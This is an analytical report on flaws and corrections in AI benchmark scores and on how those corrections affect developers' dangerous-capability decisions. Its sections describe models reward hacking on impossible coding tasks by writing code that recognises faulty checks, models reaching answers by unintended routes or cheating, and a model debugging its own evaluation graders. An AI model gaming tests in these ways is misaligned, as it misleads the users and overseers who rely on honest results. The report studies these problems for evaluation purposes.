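Epoch also recalculated the scores of some notable older models on the new version. This avoids comparing a new model's corrected score with an old model's uncorrected one.

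### Audits that begin with failures

OpenAI took a different approach when it audited two coding benchmarks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

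They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests try to load a function called "get_annotation", but the task never mentions that name, so a model that changes the program correctly and calls its function something else fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

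The audit shows that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty. Applying the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, which would give 297 faulty tasks, would be a mistake because OpenAI selected tasks that models often fail, and faulty tests are one reason models fail. The audit provides much less information about the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit. Their tests accept the solutions that o3 kept producing, so they can't be impossible to pass, but some may also accept bad solutions, and an audit of tasks that models fail won't find those.

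OpenAI found other signs that some passes were undeserved. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task didn't explicitly ask for, and roughly identified the software version that had introduced it. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, which indicates that this material was in its training data.

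This bears on the 45 coding tasks that Anthropic used for Opus 4.6, which come from the same benchmark. Anthropic published that result in the same month as OpenAI's audit. Two regraded tasks would be enough to reverse the verdict, and the model failed nearly 24 on average. The overlap between Anthropic's 45 tasks and OpenAI's 138 is unclear, so the 59.4% doesn't apply here either. But two faulty tasks would be only about 8% of the failures, and after the audit that seems quite likely. This is a strong reason to recheck the tasks, and to recheck all 45 of them, since the model may also have remembered some solutions. (It is less urgent than it might be, because Anthropic relied mainly on other evidence.)

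After its first audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation. An automatic filter checked all 731 public tasks, along with the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher then reviewed those 286 and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, five to a task, also reviewed them and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

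That estimate depends on the filter, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks it didn't flag. If a tenth of those were also broken, the engineers' total would rise from 34% to about 40%. Checking even 50 of the 445, chosen at random, would have shown whether this is a serious problem.

Unlike the first audit, the second looked for tests that were too easy to pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. The models' scores also suggest that broken tasks produce wrong passes as well as wrong fails. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some of those solutions may be correct, but an evaluator can't correct the score by giving the model a point for every broken task it failed without also reviewing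 its passes.

### Using the models' answers to find suspects

Experts can't read thousands of questions every time somebody reports an error. Truong and colleagues at Stanford developed a way to choose which ones to read first. It starts with a table of which models answered which questions correctly. If a single ability explains the scores, a stronger model should be more likely than a weaker one to answer any given question correctly. The researchers express this with the formula behind the Chatbot Arena ranking, but replace the second model's strength with the question's difficulty.

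The results on any two questions should therefore be positively correlated, and so should the results on one question and the total score. If the models that do best overall tend to fail a question that weaker models pass, the question may be flawed. For example, the safety benchmark AIR-Bench includes a request, in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". The request was meant to test whether a model would write something demeaning about a group of people. Models that didn't realise "bird" meant a woman wrote about an actual bird, and got better marks.

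Experts reviewed the 50 questions that the method flagged as most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. That figure measures how well the method finds flawed questions. It can't be used to estimate how many questions in the whole benchmark are flawed, because the experts saw only the ones that looked worst.

The method also misses some faulty questions. None of the statistical signals that the team tried on GSM8K found all 88 questions that an earlier revision had labelled as faulty. A question that every model fails has no correlation with anything, so the method can't rank it. Anthropic's rule of thumb is more useful for such questions. It says that an item is probably broken if a frontier model fails it on every trial. The method can also flag a good question because it tests a different skill from the rest.

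The main obstacle for evaluators of dangerous capabilities is getting enough data. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations. A developer testing one new model on a private set of questions will have results from far fewer models and organisations.

### Everything, a sample, or only the item

The evaluator should recheck everything if the test is short, or if only a few more errors would reverse the verdict. Many tests of dangerous capabilities meet both conditions. Each of the 45 coding tasks may take an engineer more than an hour, so rechecking them all is substantial work, but far less than developing the model. She should also recheck everything if the error projected from a random sample is close to the margin, or if she wants to use corrections from a one-sided review.

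Reviewing a random sample of the other items makes sense when the test is long, the margin is wide and the evaluator doesn't know what caused the error. The sample should include both passes and failures, and preferably the reviewers shouldn't see the original marks. OpenAI's engineers similarly formed their own view of each SWE-bench Pro task before they saw the automatic analysis. If the model made several attempts at each item, the sample should include individual attempts, because a grader can mark one attempt correctly and another wrongly.

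The evaluator can correct only the one item if she can show that the cause of the error didn't affect any others. Suppose she typed B instead of C when she copied the answer to item 7 from the author's list. If she compares the other 199 answers with the list and they all match, she has ruled out further copying errors. Believing that it was probably just a typing mistake is not enough, because people who make one often make others, and the comparison takes only a few minutes. She can also stop if the margin is so wide that no plausible number of errors could close it, provided that she records this one.

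Whichever she chooses, she should recheck a few of the corrected items. The FRC requires auditors to do this when a company has, at their request, examined part of its accounts and fixed the errors it found. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and then keeping 500, but at least 82 of those 500 turned out to be faulty. In GSM8K, Truong and colleagues found 16 faulty questions that the earlier revision had missed.

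## What have corrections to published AI results changed?

Published corrections to AI results have often moved a score by a fraction of a percentage point without changing any conclusions. A few have had much larger effects, including one that reversed a comparison between two Claude models and another that moved a model past the score at which researchers had planned to open a new, private test. Other changes that look like corrections came from new scoring rules or calculations. OpenAI also changed some of its launch figures for GPT-6 Astra without explaining each change.

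### Three answers out of a thousand

Anthropic adds a changelog, a dated list of edits, to the reports it publishes about its models. The Opus 4.6 changelog includes corrections to results on two large tests. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that a model answers by searching the web, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard academic questions. Anthropic gives no credit on either test for an answer that the model reached by an unintended route. After publication, the company used a better detector and found such answers that the original had missed.

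On Humanity's Last Exam, the detector found three more such answers, and the score with tools fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. On BrowseComp, it found three in the best run by a single agent (one copy of the model working alone). Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score fell from 1,063 correct answers (83.97%) to 1,060 (83.73%). These are corrections in the strict sense, because the answers should never have counted under Anthropic's own rules.

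Anthropic had called Opus 4.6 state of the art on both tests, and it kept that claim. The BrowseComp correction could have overturned that claim only if a competitor had been less than a quarter of a point behind. BrowseComp has so many questions that three wrong marks barely change the score, but three regrades could move the score by 6.7 points on the 45 coding tasks that Anthropic used in its safety assessment.

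An even smaller edit changed Opus 4.5's score on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions with images, from 70.7% to 70.6%. Anthropic had included this older model for comparison with Opus 4.6, which scored 73.9% under the same conditions, so the edit could hardly have affected anyone's choice between the two.

### Marking an answer wrong or running the problem again

Anthropic also tested a team of agents on BrowseComp, with one agent assigning work to the others. The better detector found 11 answers reached by an unintended route. This time the company blocked that route and reran the 11 problems. The model solved eight and failed three, which lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

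Both BrowseComp scores fell by 0.24 points, but for different reasons. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of the team's answers wrong, as it did with the single agent's three, the team would have scored 85.94%. At a hypothetical threshold of 86%, the team would pass under the method Anthropic used but fail if all 11 answers were marked wrong.

Marking the answers wrong is quick, and it makes sense if the evaluator wants to count only what the model achieved properly at the time. But it assumes the model could not have solved those problems any other way, and in the second run the model solved most of them. Running the problems again gives a better estimate of ability, but it takes more work and is reliable only if the evaluator has closed off the unintended route.

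Using different methods for two scores also affects the comparison between them. Anthropic reported that the team beat the best single agent by 2.8 points. If Anthropic had marked all the invalid answers wrong for both scores, the lead would have been 2.2 points. The conclusion that the team is ahead still stands, but about a fifth of the reported lead depends on how Anthropic handled 14 answers.

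Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setting. The scores from runs with lower limits on how much text the model could process before answering remain as first published. Anthropic's claim that a higher limit improves performance probably still holds, because removing invalid answers could only lower those other scores. It is less certain that the rechecked setting still scores highest, because any other setting that originally scored less than 0.24 points lower and had no invalid answers would now be ahead.

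### When one problem is worth two points

In January 2026, before it audited the whole benchmark, Epoch AI fixed two FrontierMath problems that were each worth much more than a BrowseComp question. Both were in Tier 4, which then had 50 problems. Epoch had published two as examples and scored models on the other 48, so each scored problem was worth about 2.1 percentage points.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that one of the two problems had a faulty grader. The models had been asked the right question, so Epoch could regrade their saved answers without rerunning the models. Five entries had solved the problem: GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, and GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort (medium, high and xhigh).

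The other problem had an error in its wording, so the models had answered a different question from the one Epoch meant to ask. Regrading could not fix this. Epoch corrected the wording and reran the problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it.

Epoch's changelog doesn't give the scores before and after the correction, but if the old version had marked all these answers wrong, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort each gained about 4.2 points, and the other three entries gained 2.1. The correction could have changed the order of models that were close together. For instance, it moved GPT-5.2 at high effort up by one problem relative to the same model at xhigh effort, although nobody would expect longer reasoning to make a model do worse. With a single attempt at the corrected problem, the difference may be luck.

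The 10% cut-off saved work, and a model that solves almost nothing on Tier 4 is unlikely to solve one particular problem. But the cut-off could leave a weaker model's score too low. A model that had solved four of the 48 problems (8.3%) didn't get another attempt, though solving the corrected problem would have raised its score to 10.4%. This would matter to anyone who used 10% as a threshold.

Epoch also found an error in the wording of a public problem from the easier tiers. Several models had correctly answered the question as worded and had presumably lost the point. Epoch fixed the wording but did not change the old scores, because it publishes those problems only as illustrations. That seems reasonable, since its main scores don't include them.

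Connection errors were a larger source of doubt about some of these scores than the two faulty problems. When Epoch tested Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, three problems failed repeatedly because of errors in the connection to the model, and Epoch marked them wrong. Gemini scored 19%, with a standard error of 6 points. If it had solved all three, it would have scored 25%. Grok 4 scored 2%, but eight of the 48 problems ran into such errors, so it may never have had a proper chance to solve them. Epoch had decided to count failed connections as wrong answers and disclosed this, so these were not scoring mistakes.

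### A corrected number beside an uncorrected conclusion

The most serious error in Anthropic's changelogs concerns Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic had tested how often the models reward hacked, which means using a workaround to satisfy the letter of a task without doing what the user wanted. In one test, the models received impossible coding tasks, for example because a check contained a bug. An honest model should report the problem, but a model might instead hack the task by writing code that recognises the faulty check and returns whatever answer passes it.

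Anthropic ran the test with and without an instruction telling the model to write a general solution and report any infeasible task. With the instruction, it originally reported hacking rates of 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic later found an error in the Opus 4 figure and changed the rates to 19% for Opus 4 and 7% for Sonnet 4. Opus 4's reported rate went from half of Sonnet 4's to nearly three times as high.

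The company corrected the table in September 2025 but left the old caption below it. According to the caption, Opus 4 performed best on this test, which indicated that it "may be more steerable" than Sonnet 4. The corrected rates support the opposite conclusion. The caption also says the instruction reduced hacking by a factor of more than 9 for Opus 4 and 4.5 for Sonnet 4. Both models hacked on 51% of tasks without the instruction, so the correct factors are about 2.7 for Opus 4 and 7.3 for Sonnet 4.

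This correction changed the conclusion about steerability. Anthropic's other conclusion in the same caption, that both models were large improvements over the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, still holds by a wide margin, because Sonnet 3.7 hacked on 80% of tasks even with the instruction.

Someone who relied mainly on this test to choose between the two models for unsupervised coding could have picked the wrong one because of the original figures. The sentence about steerability could still mislead a reader who doesn't recalculate the comparison. Anthropic used other tests to decide which safeguards the models needed, so the error didn't affect that decision.

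Anthropic published the correct figures in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, a newer model, four weeks before it fixed the original report. The addendum described Opus 4 as somewhat worse than Sonnet 4 on average across Anthropic's reward-hacking tests. During those four weeks, readers could come away with different views of the two models depending on which document they read.

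### What changelogs leave out

Anthropic's better entries give the date, the old and new scores, the reason for the change and the number of answers involved. A reader who also knows the number of questions on the test can check the arithmetic, as with the 1,063 correct answers on BrowseComp. But the entries don't identify which conclusions the company reconsidered, and the uncorrected caption shows why that matters.

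A correction can be important even if no item was marked wrongly. In November 2025, Anthropic replaced a chart of Opus 4.5's scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, because the original showed scores on the public test puzzles instead of a semi-private set. The company also corrected its account of the training data, which had included the public test puzzles. Every mark in the original may have been right, but the scores were poor evidence that the model could solve new puzzles, because it had trained on the ones it was tested on. The changelog doesn't give the old or new scores, and it lists the change alongside corrections of typing errors.

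An error in the description of a test can also mislead readers. Anthropic originally reported that it ran one of its tests of Claude Opus 4.8 with a limit of 1 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). It later corrected the description to say that there was no limit, which changed no scores. But Opus 4.6 had improved meaningfully on BrowseComp when its limit rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens, so a reader who believed the original description might have expected the same performance from a much cheaper run.

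In one edit to the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic corrected the description of its commitment to write sabotage risk reports. It changed "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to "all future frontier models" to match the original commitment. But that commitment, in the Opus 4.5 report, covered frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5, and the new wording omits "clearly". That word could matter more than any of the small score changes if a future model is only slightly better than Opus 4.5.

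### Regrading by hand before declaring a test solved

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Its hardest version had 45 tasks. Its developers also kept a private set of tasks based on other papers, which they planned to open once an agent passed 80%.

In November 2025, Opus 4.5 had a reported score of 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in a different harness, Anthropic's coding software Claude Code, and it scored 78%. The higher score came from a new run, not a correction. Carlini also noticed that some of the remaining failures looked like grading errors.

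The graders had set the range of acceptable answers for each task based on how much their own results varied over three runs. When all three results were identical, the range allowed almost no variation, and the grader could reject a correct answer because of a tiny rounding difference. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader rejected valid interpretations.

The researchers checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand and accepted them on eight affected tasks. They also removed one task that needed data from a dead web address. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, posted on 3 December, they reported a new score of 95%, declared the test solved and announced that they would open the private set.

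The regrading came before the claim that the test was solved, and it also determined whether the score met the 80% rule. The automatic score was 35 out of 45, or 77.8%, so one or two regrades would have raised it past 80%. The researchers hadn't set a threshold for calling the test solved, but that claim would have been hard to make with ten failures out of 45.

The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. Adding eight regraded answers to the original 35 correct ones should give 43 out of the remaining 44 tasks, or 97.7%, but the researchers reported two failures, which means 42 out of 44, or 95.5%. Perhaps the grader had already accepted one of the eight answers, or had given the model credit for the task that was later removed. The difference doesn't affect either conclusion, but readers can't tell which explanation is right.

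The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows a hand-checked score only for the top entry. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in second place, still has its automatic score of 62.2%, or 28 tasks. The same strict grader may have rejected some of its correct answers. Even if it gained all eight tasks, it would have 36 out of 44, or 81.8%, so Opus 4.5 would stay first. But Sonnet 4.5 would also have passed 80%.

The December check found only errors that had lowered the score. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later looked for errors in both directions. They used language models to search records of what the agents had done, then read every failed attempt and every flagged one. They checked whether failed attempts had actually solved the task and whether passing attempts had reproduced the paper properly. They also looked for tasks where an agent could read the answer from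 an existing file.

They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. They fixed or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 89.7% (35 of 39) on the revised test. Because the tasks are different, this result can't show exactly how much the shortcuts had inflated the earlier 95.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the new score runs from 76% to 96%, so the model's true pass rate may not be above 80%.

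The broader claim that agents could now do almost all of these tasks held up. The best agent, which used Opus 4.6, scored 100% on the new version, and several others scored 97.4%. Nadgir and colleagues also tested agents on 19 tasks, mostly from other fields such as physics and engineering, and two agents solved them all.

Many of the grading errors were hard to see until agents improved. When the researchers built the test, the best agent solved about 20% of the tasks, and an unfair grader makes little difference when an agent doesn't reach a correct answer. Once an agent solves nearly every task, grading errors can account for most of its remaining failures, as they did here.

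### New scoring rules and new calculations

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and then win in as few actions as possible. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game and that the best AI systems scored below 1%.

The score depends on how many actions a person needs. According to The Decoder, the standard at launch in March 2026 was the second-best of ten first-time players. In April, the ARC Prize foundation replaced this with the median player on each level. Its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) also lists an increase in the maximum score per level from 1.0 to 1.15 times the human standard.

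The new standard raises scores because it compares a model with the median player instead of the second-best, who needs fewer actions. In an invented example, the second-best player finishes a level in 10 actions, the median player in 14, and a model in 40. The scoring formula squares the ratio of the human's actions to the model's, so the same 40 actions would score (10/40)², or 6.25%, under the old rule and (14/40)², or 12.25%, under the new one.

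The best score in the foundation's paper rose from 0.37% in the March version to 0.50% in the April version, and the leader changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to Opus 4.6. The changelog lists new versions of several games on the same day as the new rules, so the change in the scoring formula may not explain the whole rise.

The correction did not affect the claim that AI scored below 1%. It did determine which model was ahead, but a lead of a fraction of a point meant little on a test that every model was failing. The headline figure was inconsistent even at launch, when ARC Prize (2026) announced the test with a best AI score of 0.26% rather than 0.37%. Both figures support the claim that AI scored below 1%.

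ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scoring rules changed because the old standard depended too much on luck, since one unusually efficient player could set it for everyone. The old maximum also kept a person from scoring 100% if they beat the standard easily on most levels but fell slightly short of it on one. This change was not a correction, because nobody had scored a game wrongly under the original rules.

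The rule change hardly mattered when the best score was below 1%, but now that models are good at the games, it affects what "human parity" means. In September 2026, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with a harness that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and describes this as surpassing human parity. Since April, that standard has been the median player. Under the original rule, it was the second-best of ten. Astra may well have met the original standard too, because it used about half as many actions as the median player on average.

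Changing a calculation can have a similar effect without changing any marks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. In March 2026, METR fixed a problem in the statistical model behind these estimates, and the values for recent models fell by up to 20%. A horizon of ten hours could become eight, which would reverse a conclusion that required at least nine.

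METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. All three figures can be correct under different scoring rules, so anyone comparing the model with a threshold of, say, 40 hours has to choose a rule first. Anthropic also had to choose how to score its 11 BrowseComp answers, but that choice affected the score by less than a percentage point.

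### OpenAI's changing launch figures

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, withdrew it and then republished it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that several figures differed between archived copies. OpenAI told her it could not disclose why it had withdrawn the page, but said the reason was unrelated to the figures.

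The hallucination rate, a measure of how often the model makes things up, changed most visibly. For Astra, it was 4.2% in the early copies, 2% by 5.20 that afternoon, and 4.2% again by the following evening. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back to 12.2%.

The conclusion that Astra hallucinated less than Sol never changed, but the size of the improvement did. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's with the original figures and about a fifth with the temporary ones. A company deciding whether to pay for the newer model might care about that difference.

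An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, harness and run. The company had made "fixes" so that the figures would be its best estimate of how the available models perform.

Chance could explain a move from 4.2% to 2% only if the test was fairly small. Two runs could easily differ that much with 200 items, but would be very unlikely to with 2,000. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that OpenAI's technical report on Astra doesn't give the number of items. Chance is also a poor explanation for the return to exactly 4.2% and 12.2%. It seems more likely that OpenAI restored an earlier set of results, though the company hasn't confirmed this.

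The FrontierMath scores changed too. On Tier 4, Astra stayed at 97.6%, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, and Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and back. These percentages all fit a test of 41 problems, the number left in the corrected Tier 4 after excluding two public examples. Fable 5.1 would then have gone from 36 correct answers to 32 and then to 34. Astra was ahead each time, but its lead over Fable 5.1 would have grown from four problems to eight before falling to six.

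OpenAI did explain one change. Sol's score on OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%. The company was considering changing it back because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. This was a mistake in choosing which result to publish, and doesn't suggest that anyone had marked an answer wrongly. A note on the page described the scores as the maximum at any effort level, which readers could have taken to include levels that OpenAI doesn't sell.

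Reuel and Hardy suggested that OpenAI might be rerunning tests under different conditions until it got better scores, which would help its marketing. The changes don't clearly support this. Some made Astra look better, but others raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a health test, and the higher ExploitBench score made Sol look more competitive with Astra. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the updates, because the model version and test settings often change in the last days before a launch.

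Chen's explanation fits the changes between OpenAI's draft and its first published page better than it fits the later changes. He also wanted companies to report what had changed in a test whenever they revise a score. Without that information, readers can't tell whether OpenAI corrected wrong marks, reran the tests or chose different results.

### Which changes mattered

The table sorts the cases by their effect on a particular conclusion. Only the changes to BrowseComp, Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and CORE-Bench are clearly corrections to individual items.

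| Case | Change | Conclusion at stake | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam | 53.1% to 53.0% | It is state of the art | Immaterial |
| Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, single agent | 83.97% to 83.73% | It is state of the art | Immaterial |
| Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, team of agents | 86.81% to 86.57% | A team beats a single agent | Immaterial |
| ARC-AGI-3 scoring rules | Best score 0.37% to 0.50% | AI scores below 1% | Immaterial |
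| ARC-AGI-3 scoring rules | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to Opus 4.6 | Which model leads | Decisive |
| Two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems | Gains of about 2.1 or 4.2 points for five entries | How close models compare | Material |
| Opus 4.5 on ARC-AGI-1 | Public puzzles replaced by semi-private ones | How well it solves new puzzles | Material |
| METR's statistical model | Recent time horizons down by up to 20% | How long a task models can complete | Material |
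| GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate | 4.2% to 2% to 4.2% | How much it improves on Sol | Material |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on impossible tasks | 5% to 19%, and 10% to 7% | Opus 4 hacks less when told not to | Decisive |
| Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench | 77.8% to 95.5% | No agent has passed 80% | Decisive |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's treatment of cheating | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | Whether it passes a threshold of 40 hours | Decisive |

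## When should a correction change a decision about dangerous capabilities?

A correction should change a decision about dangerous capabilities if the decision relied on the corrected result and the remaining evidence can't support it. Most corrections to a single test don't change the decision, because developers base it on several kinds of evidence. But once a model has passed most of the tests that could have ruled a capability out, the decision may rest on one or two results, and a small error in those can change it.

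### From test scores to a determination

A capability determination is a developer's formal decision on whether a model is capable enough to require stronger safeguards. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic decided that the model could neither substantially help a moderately resourced state programme build biological or similar weapons nor fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

Specialist teams ran the tests and wrote a report, and a separate team criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's safety policy, then made the decision.

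The thresholds on individual tests inform this decision but don't determine it. The long virology tasks had a rule-out threshold of 50% and a rule-in threshold of 80%, with further testing for scores in between. Crossing a rule-out threshold means only that the test can no longer show that the capability is absent. Even when a score is above a rule-in threshold, the two executives make the decision by weighing all the evidence.

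A tiny correction could have taken the model's score on one virology task from 0.79 to over 0.8. This mattered little because the model had scored 0.9 on the other task, and Anthropic was going to apply its ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

Mowshowitz objects that a developer can rule out a capability even after the model passes a test meant to rule it in. Anthropic can reply that a model might pass a test without having the wider ability, for example because it has memorised some of the material. That is a good reason not to base the decision on one test. But if no test score requires the developer to reach a particular conclusion, no correction to a score does either, and outsiders can't predict which findings would change the developer's conclusion.

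### When one result carries the decision

Many rule-out tests measure a skill that a dangerous model would need. For example, a model that can't do most of a set of small research tasks can't replace a researcher. One well-made test that the model clearly fails may therefore be enough to rule the capability out. If a model fails five such tests and a correction turns one fail into a pass, the other four results are still good arguments for ruling the capability out. But if the model had already passed the other four, the correction removes the only argument left.

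Opus 4.6 was close to this position. According to Anthropic, its automated tests for ASL-4 biology were "largely saturated", meaning that the model scored too high on them for the tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. The company therefore relied mainly on two trials with human participants and on red-teaming, in which over a dozen experts tested how much the model could help with a biological attack.

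One of the trials shows how a few marks can decide the result. Twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to write a report on a novel biological workflow. Some could use the model and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Anthropic had registered in advance that crossing the threshold would require the group with the model to do significantly better and at least some participants to succeed fully.

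The group with the model scored about twice as high. But the expert graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed, so the second condition wasn't met. If a review found that the graders had misjudged one or two of the best reports, that condition could be met after all, even though the group average would barely change. (Whether one success would be enough depends on how Anthropic reads "at least some participants".)

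Such a correction would overturn the trial's published finding but not necessarily the determination. Anthropic could still cite the other trial, in which participants using the model made far too many serious mistakes to cross the threshold. It could also cite the red-teamers, who found the model useful for reviewing literature but not consistently capable of original ideas. But it would have to make that argument anew, because its published reasoning relied on there being no successful plan.

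A correction can also let a developer resume using a test to rule out a capability. Opus 4.6 scored just above the rule-out threshold on the weighted suite of research tasks. If a recheck lowered its score below the threshold, Anthropic could again use the test to rule out the capability. Developers have an incentive to look for corrections that lower the score, so they should recheck the tasks the model failed as carefully as those it passed.

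### Anthropic's case that its grading failures did not matter

Anthropic had Claude compare several models' results on its tests of autonomous AI research. The comparison revealed grading failures, broken task rules, and problems with the format and validation of submissions. Anthropic still believed these problems had not affected its overall characterisation of Opus 4.6. It gave three reasons: it ran 30 trials of every evaluation and checked for failures, it usually reported the maximum score, and it did not use automated tests to rule out ASL-4.

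Running 30 trials protects against random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of its trials, and the grader wrongly rejects half of its correct solutions at random. The chance that the grader accepts at least one solution in 30 trials is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. But if the grader rejects every solution saved in a certain format, and the model always uses that format, the chance is zero no matter how many trials there are. At least one of the problems Anthropic found was systematic, because the model "consistently" used forbidden solutions in the low-level code test.

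Reporting the maximum doesn't protect against a wrongly credited attempt. It also doesn't apply to tests with a threshold for the average score, such as the 45 coding tasks and a test on training a small language model.

An invalid maximum on the low-level code test could change the evidence about a dangerous capability without changing the verdict. Opus 4.6 made the code at most 190 times faster with its standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. If the run that reached 427 had used a forbidden solution, the 190 result would still exceed the threshold of 100, so the verdict would stand. But Anthropic estimated that a speedup of 300 times represents about 40 hours of expert work, and 200 times only about eight. It also took the 427 result as a sign that better tools might bring the model closer to replacing a researcher. Without that result, the case for ruling out the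 ability to replace a researcher would be stronger.

Anthropic's third reason is the best. If the company didn't use the automated tests to rule out ASL-4, errors in them can't remove the support for that decision. However, this argument is stronger for wrong passes than for wrong fails, because correcting a wrong pass makes the model look less capable and so strengthens the case for ruling out ASL-4. Correcting a wrong fail makes the model look more capable, and the people deciding would need to take that into account even if they hadn't relied on the original score.

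Opus 4.6 had few failed results left to correct. Apart from the 45 coding tasks, it fell short on a hard forecasting problem and on the complex part of a test that required it to write a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. It passed 65.83% of the complex compiler tests, below the 90% threshold. Correcting a few wrong marks wouldn't close that gap, but fixing a faulty grader that rejected a whole class of valid output might.

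Anthropic also called one group of these tests "load-bearing" in the same document, which seems to contradict its third reason. Perhaps it meant that a clear fail would have helped to rule out ASL-4, and that the tests could no longer do so once the model had passed most of them. The passes still affected the decision, because the company then had to rely on other evidence.

The statement is probably right about Anthropic's determination, but outsiders can't check it properly without knowing how many trials each problem affected and in which direction. The company acknowledged that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations and to analyse the results. It didn't think this posed a significant risk and had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. But a model can introduce a bug accidentally, so someone should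 check every change it makes to its own graders.

### How five answers became none

Anthropic based its decision about AI research mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff rather than the automated tests, so the survey needs a closer look. Anthropic asked the staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

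Eleven people thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two said the model could already replace such a researcher. So five of the 16 (31%) initially gave an answer that pointed towards the dangerous capability.

Several of these five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one. For instance, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or said it had made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify their views and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or was more pessimistic on reflection. The published result was that none of the 16 believed the model could become such a replacement.

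Anthropic had good reason to ask, because someone who thinks a model can't manage a week's work can hardly also think it can do a researcher's job, and a survey is poor evidence if people misunderstand the question. Anthropic also published the original split, but the summary mentions only the zero, not the five.

It doesn't say whether it asked the other eleven again. If it didn't, the review was one-sided in the more dangerous direction, because it covered only the answers that opposed the rule-out.

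Some of the eleven may have misread the question too. They may have imagined replacing a more senior colleague, or forgotten to allow for three months of better tools. If each of them had a 10% chance of changing to "likely" after a similar conversation, the chance that at least one would have changed is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%. The 10% is invented, but all five people Anthropic did contact changed their answers, so the question can't have been very clear.

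Inconsistent answers could also have understated the model's capabilities. Staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%. Someone who reported a gain near the top of that range but thought replacement was unlikely might have deserved a follow-up question.

Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the five had misunderstood the question and how many had changed their minds. Replacing an answer to a misunderstood question is a correction, but a new opinion formed after talking with the people running the survey is closer to a fresh trial, and the original opinion may have been just as honest. Mowshowitz suspected that the conversation might have reminded them how important it was not to say yes. There is no direct evidence of this, but the suspicion would be easier to dismiss if Anthropic had put the same questions to all 16.

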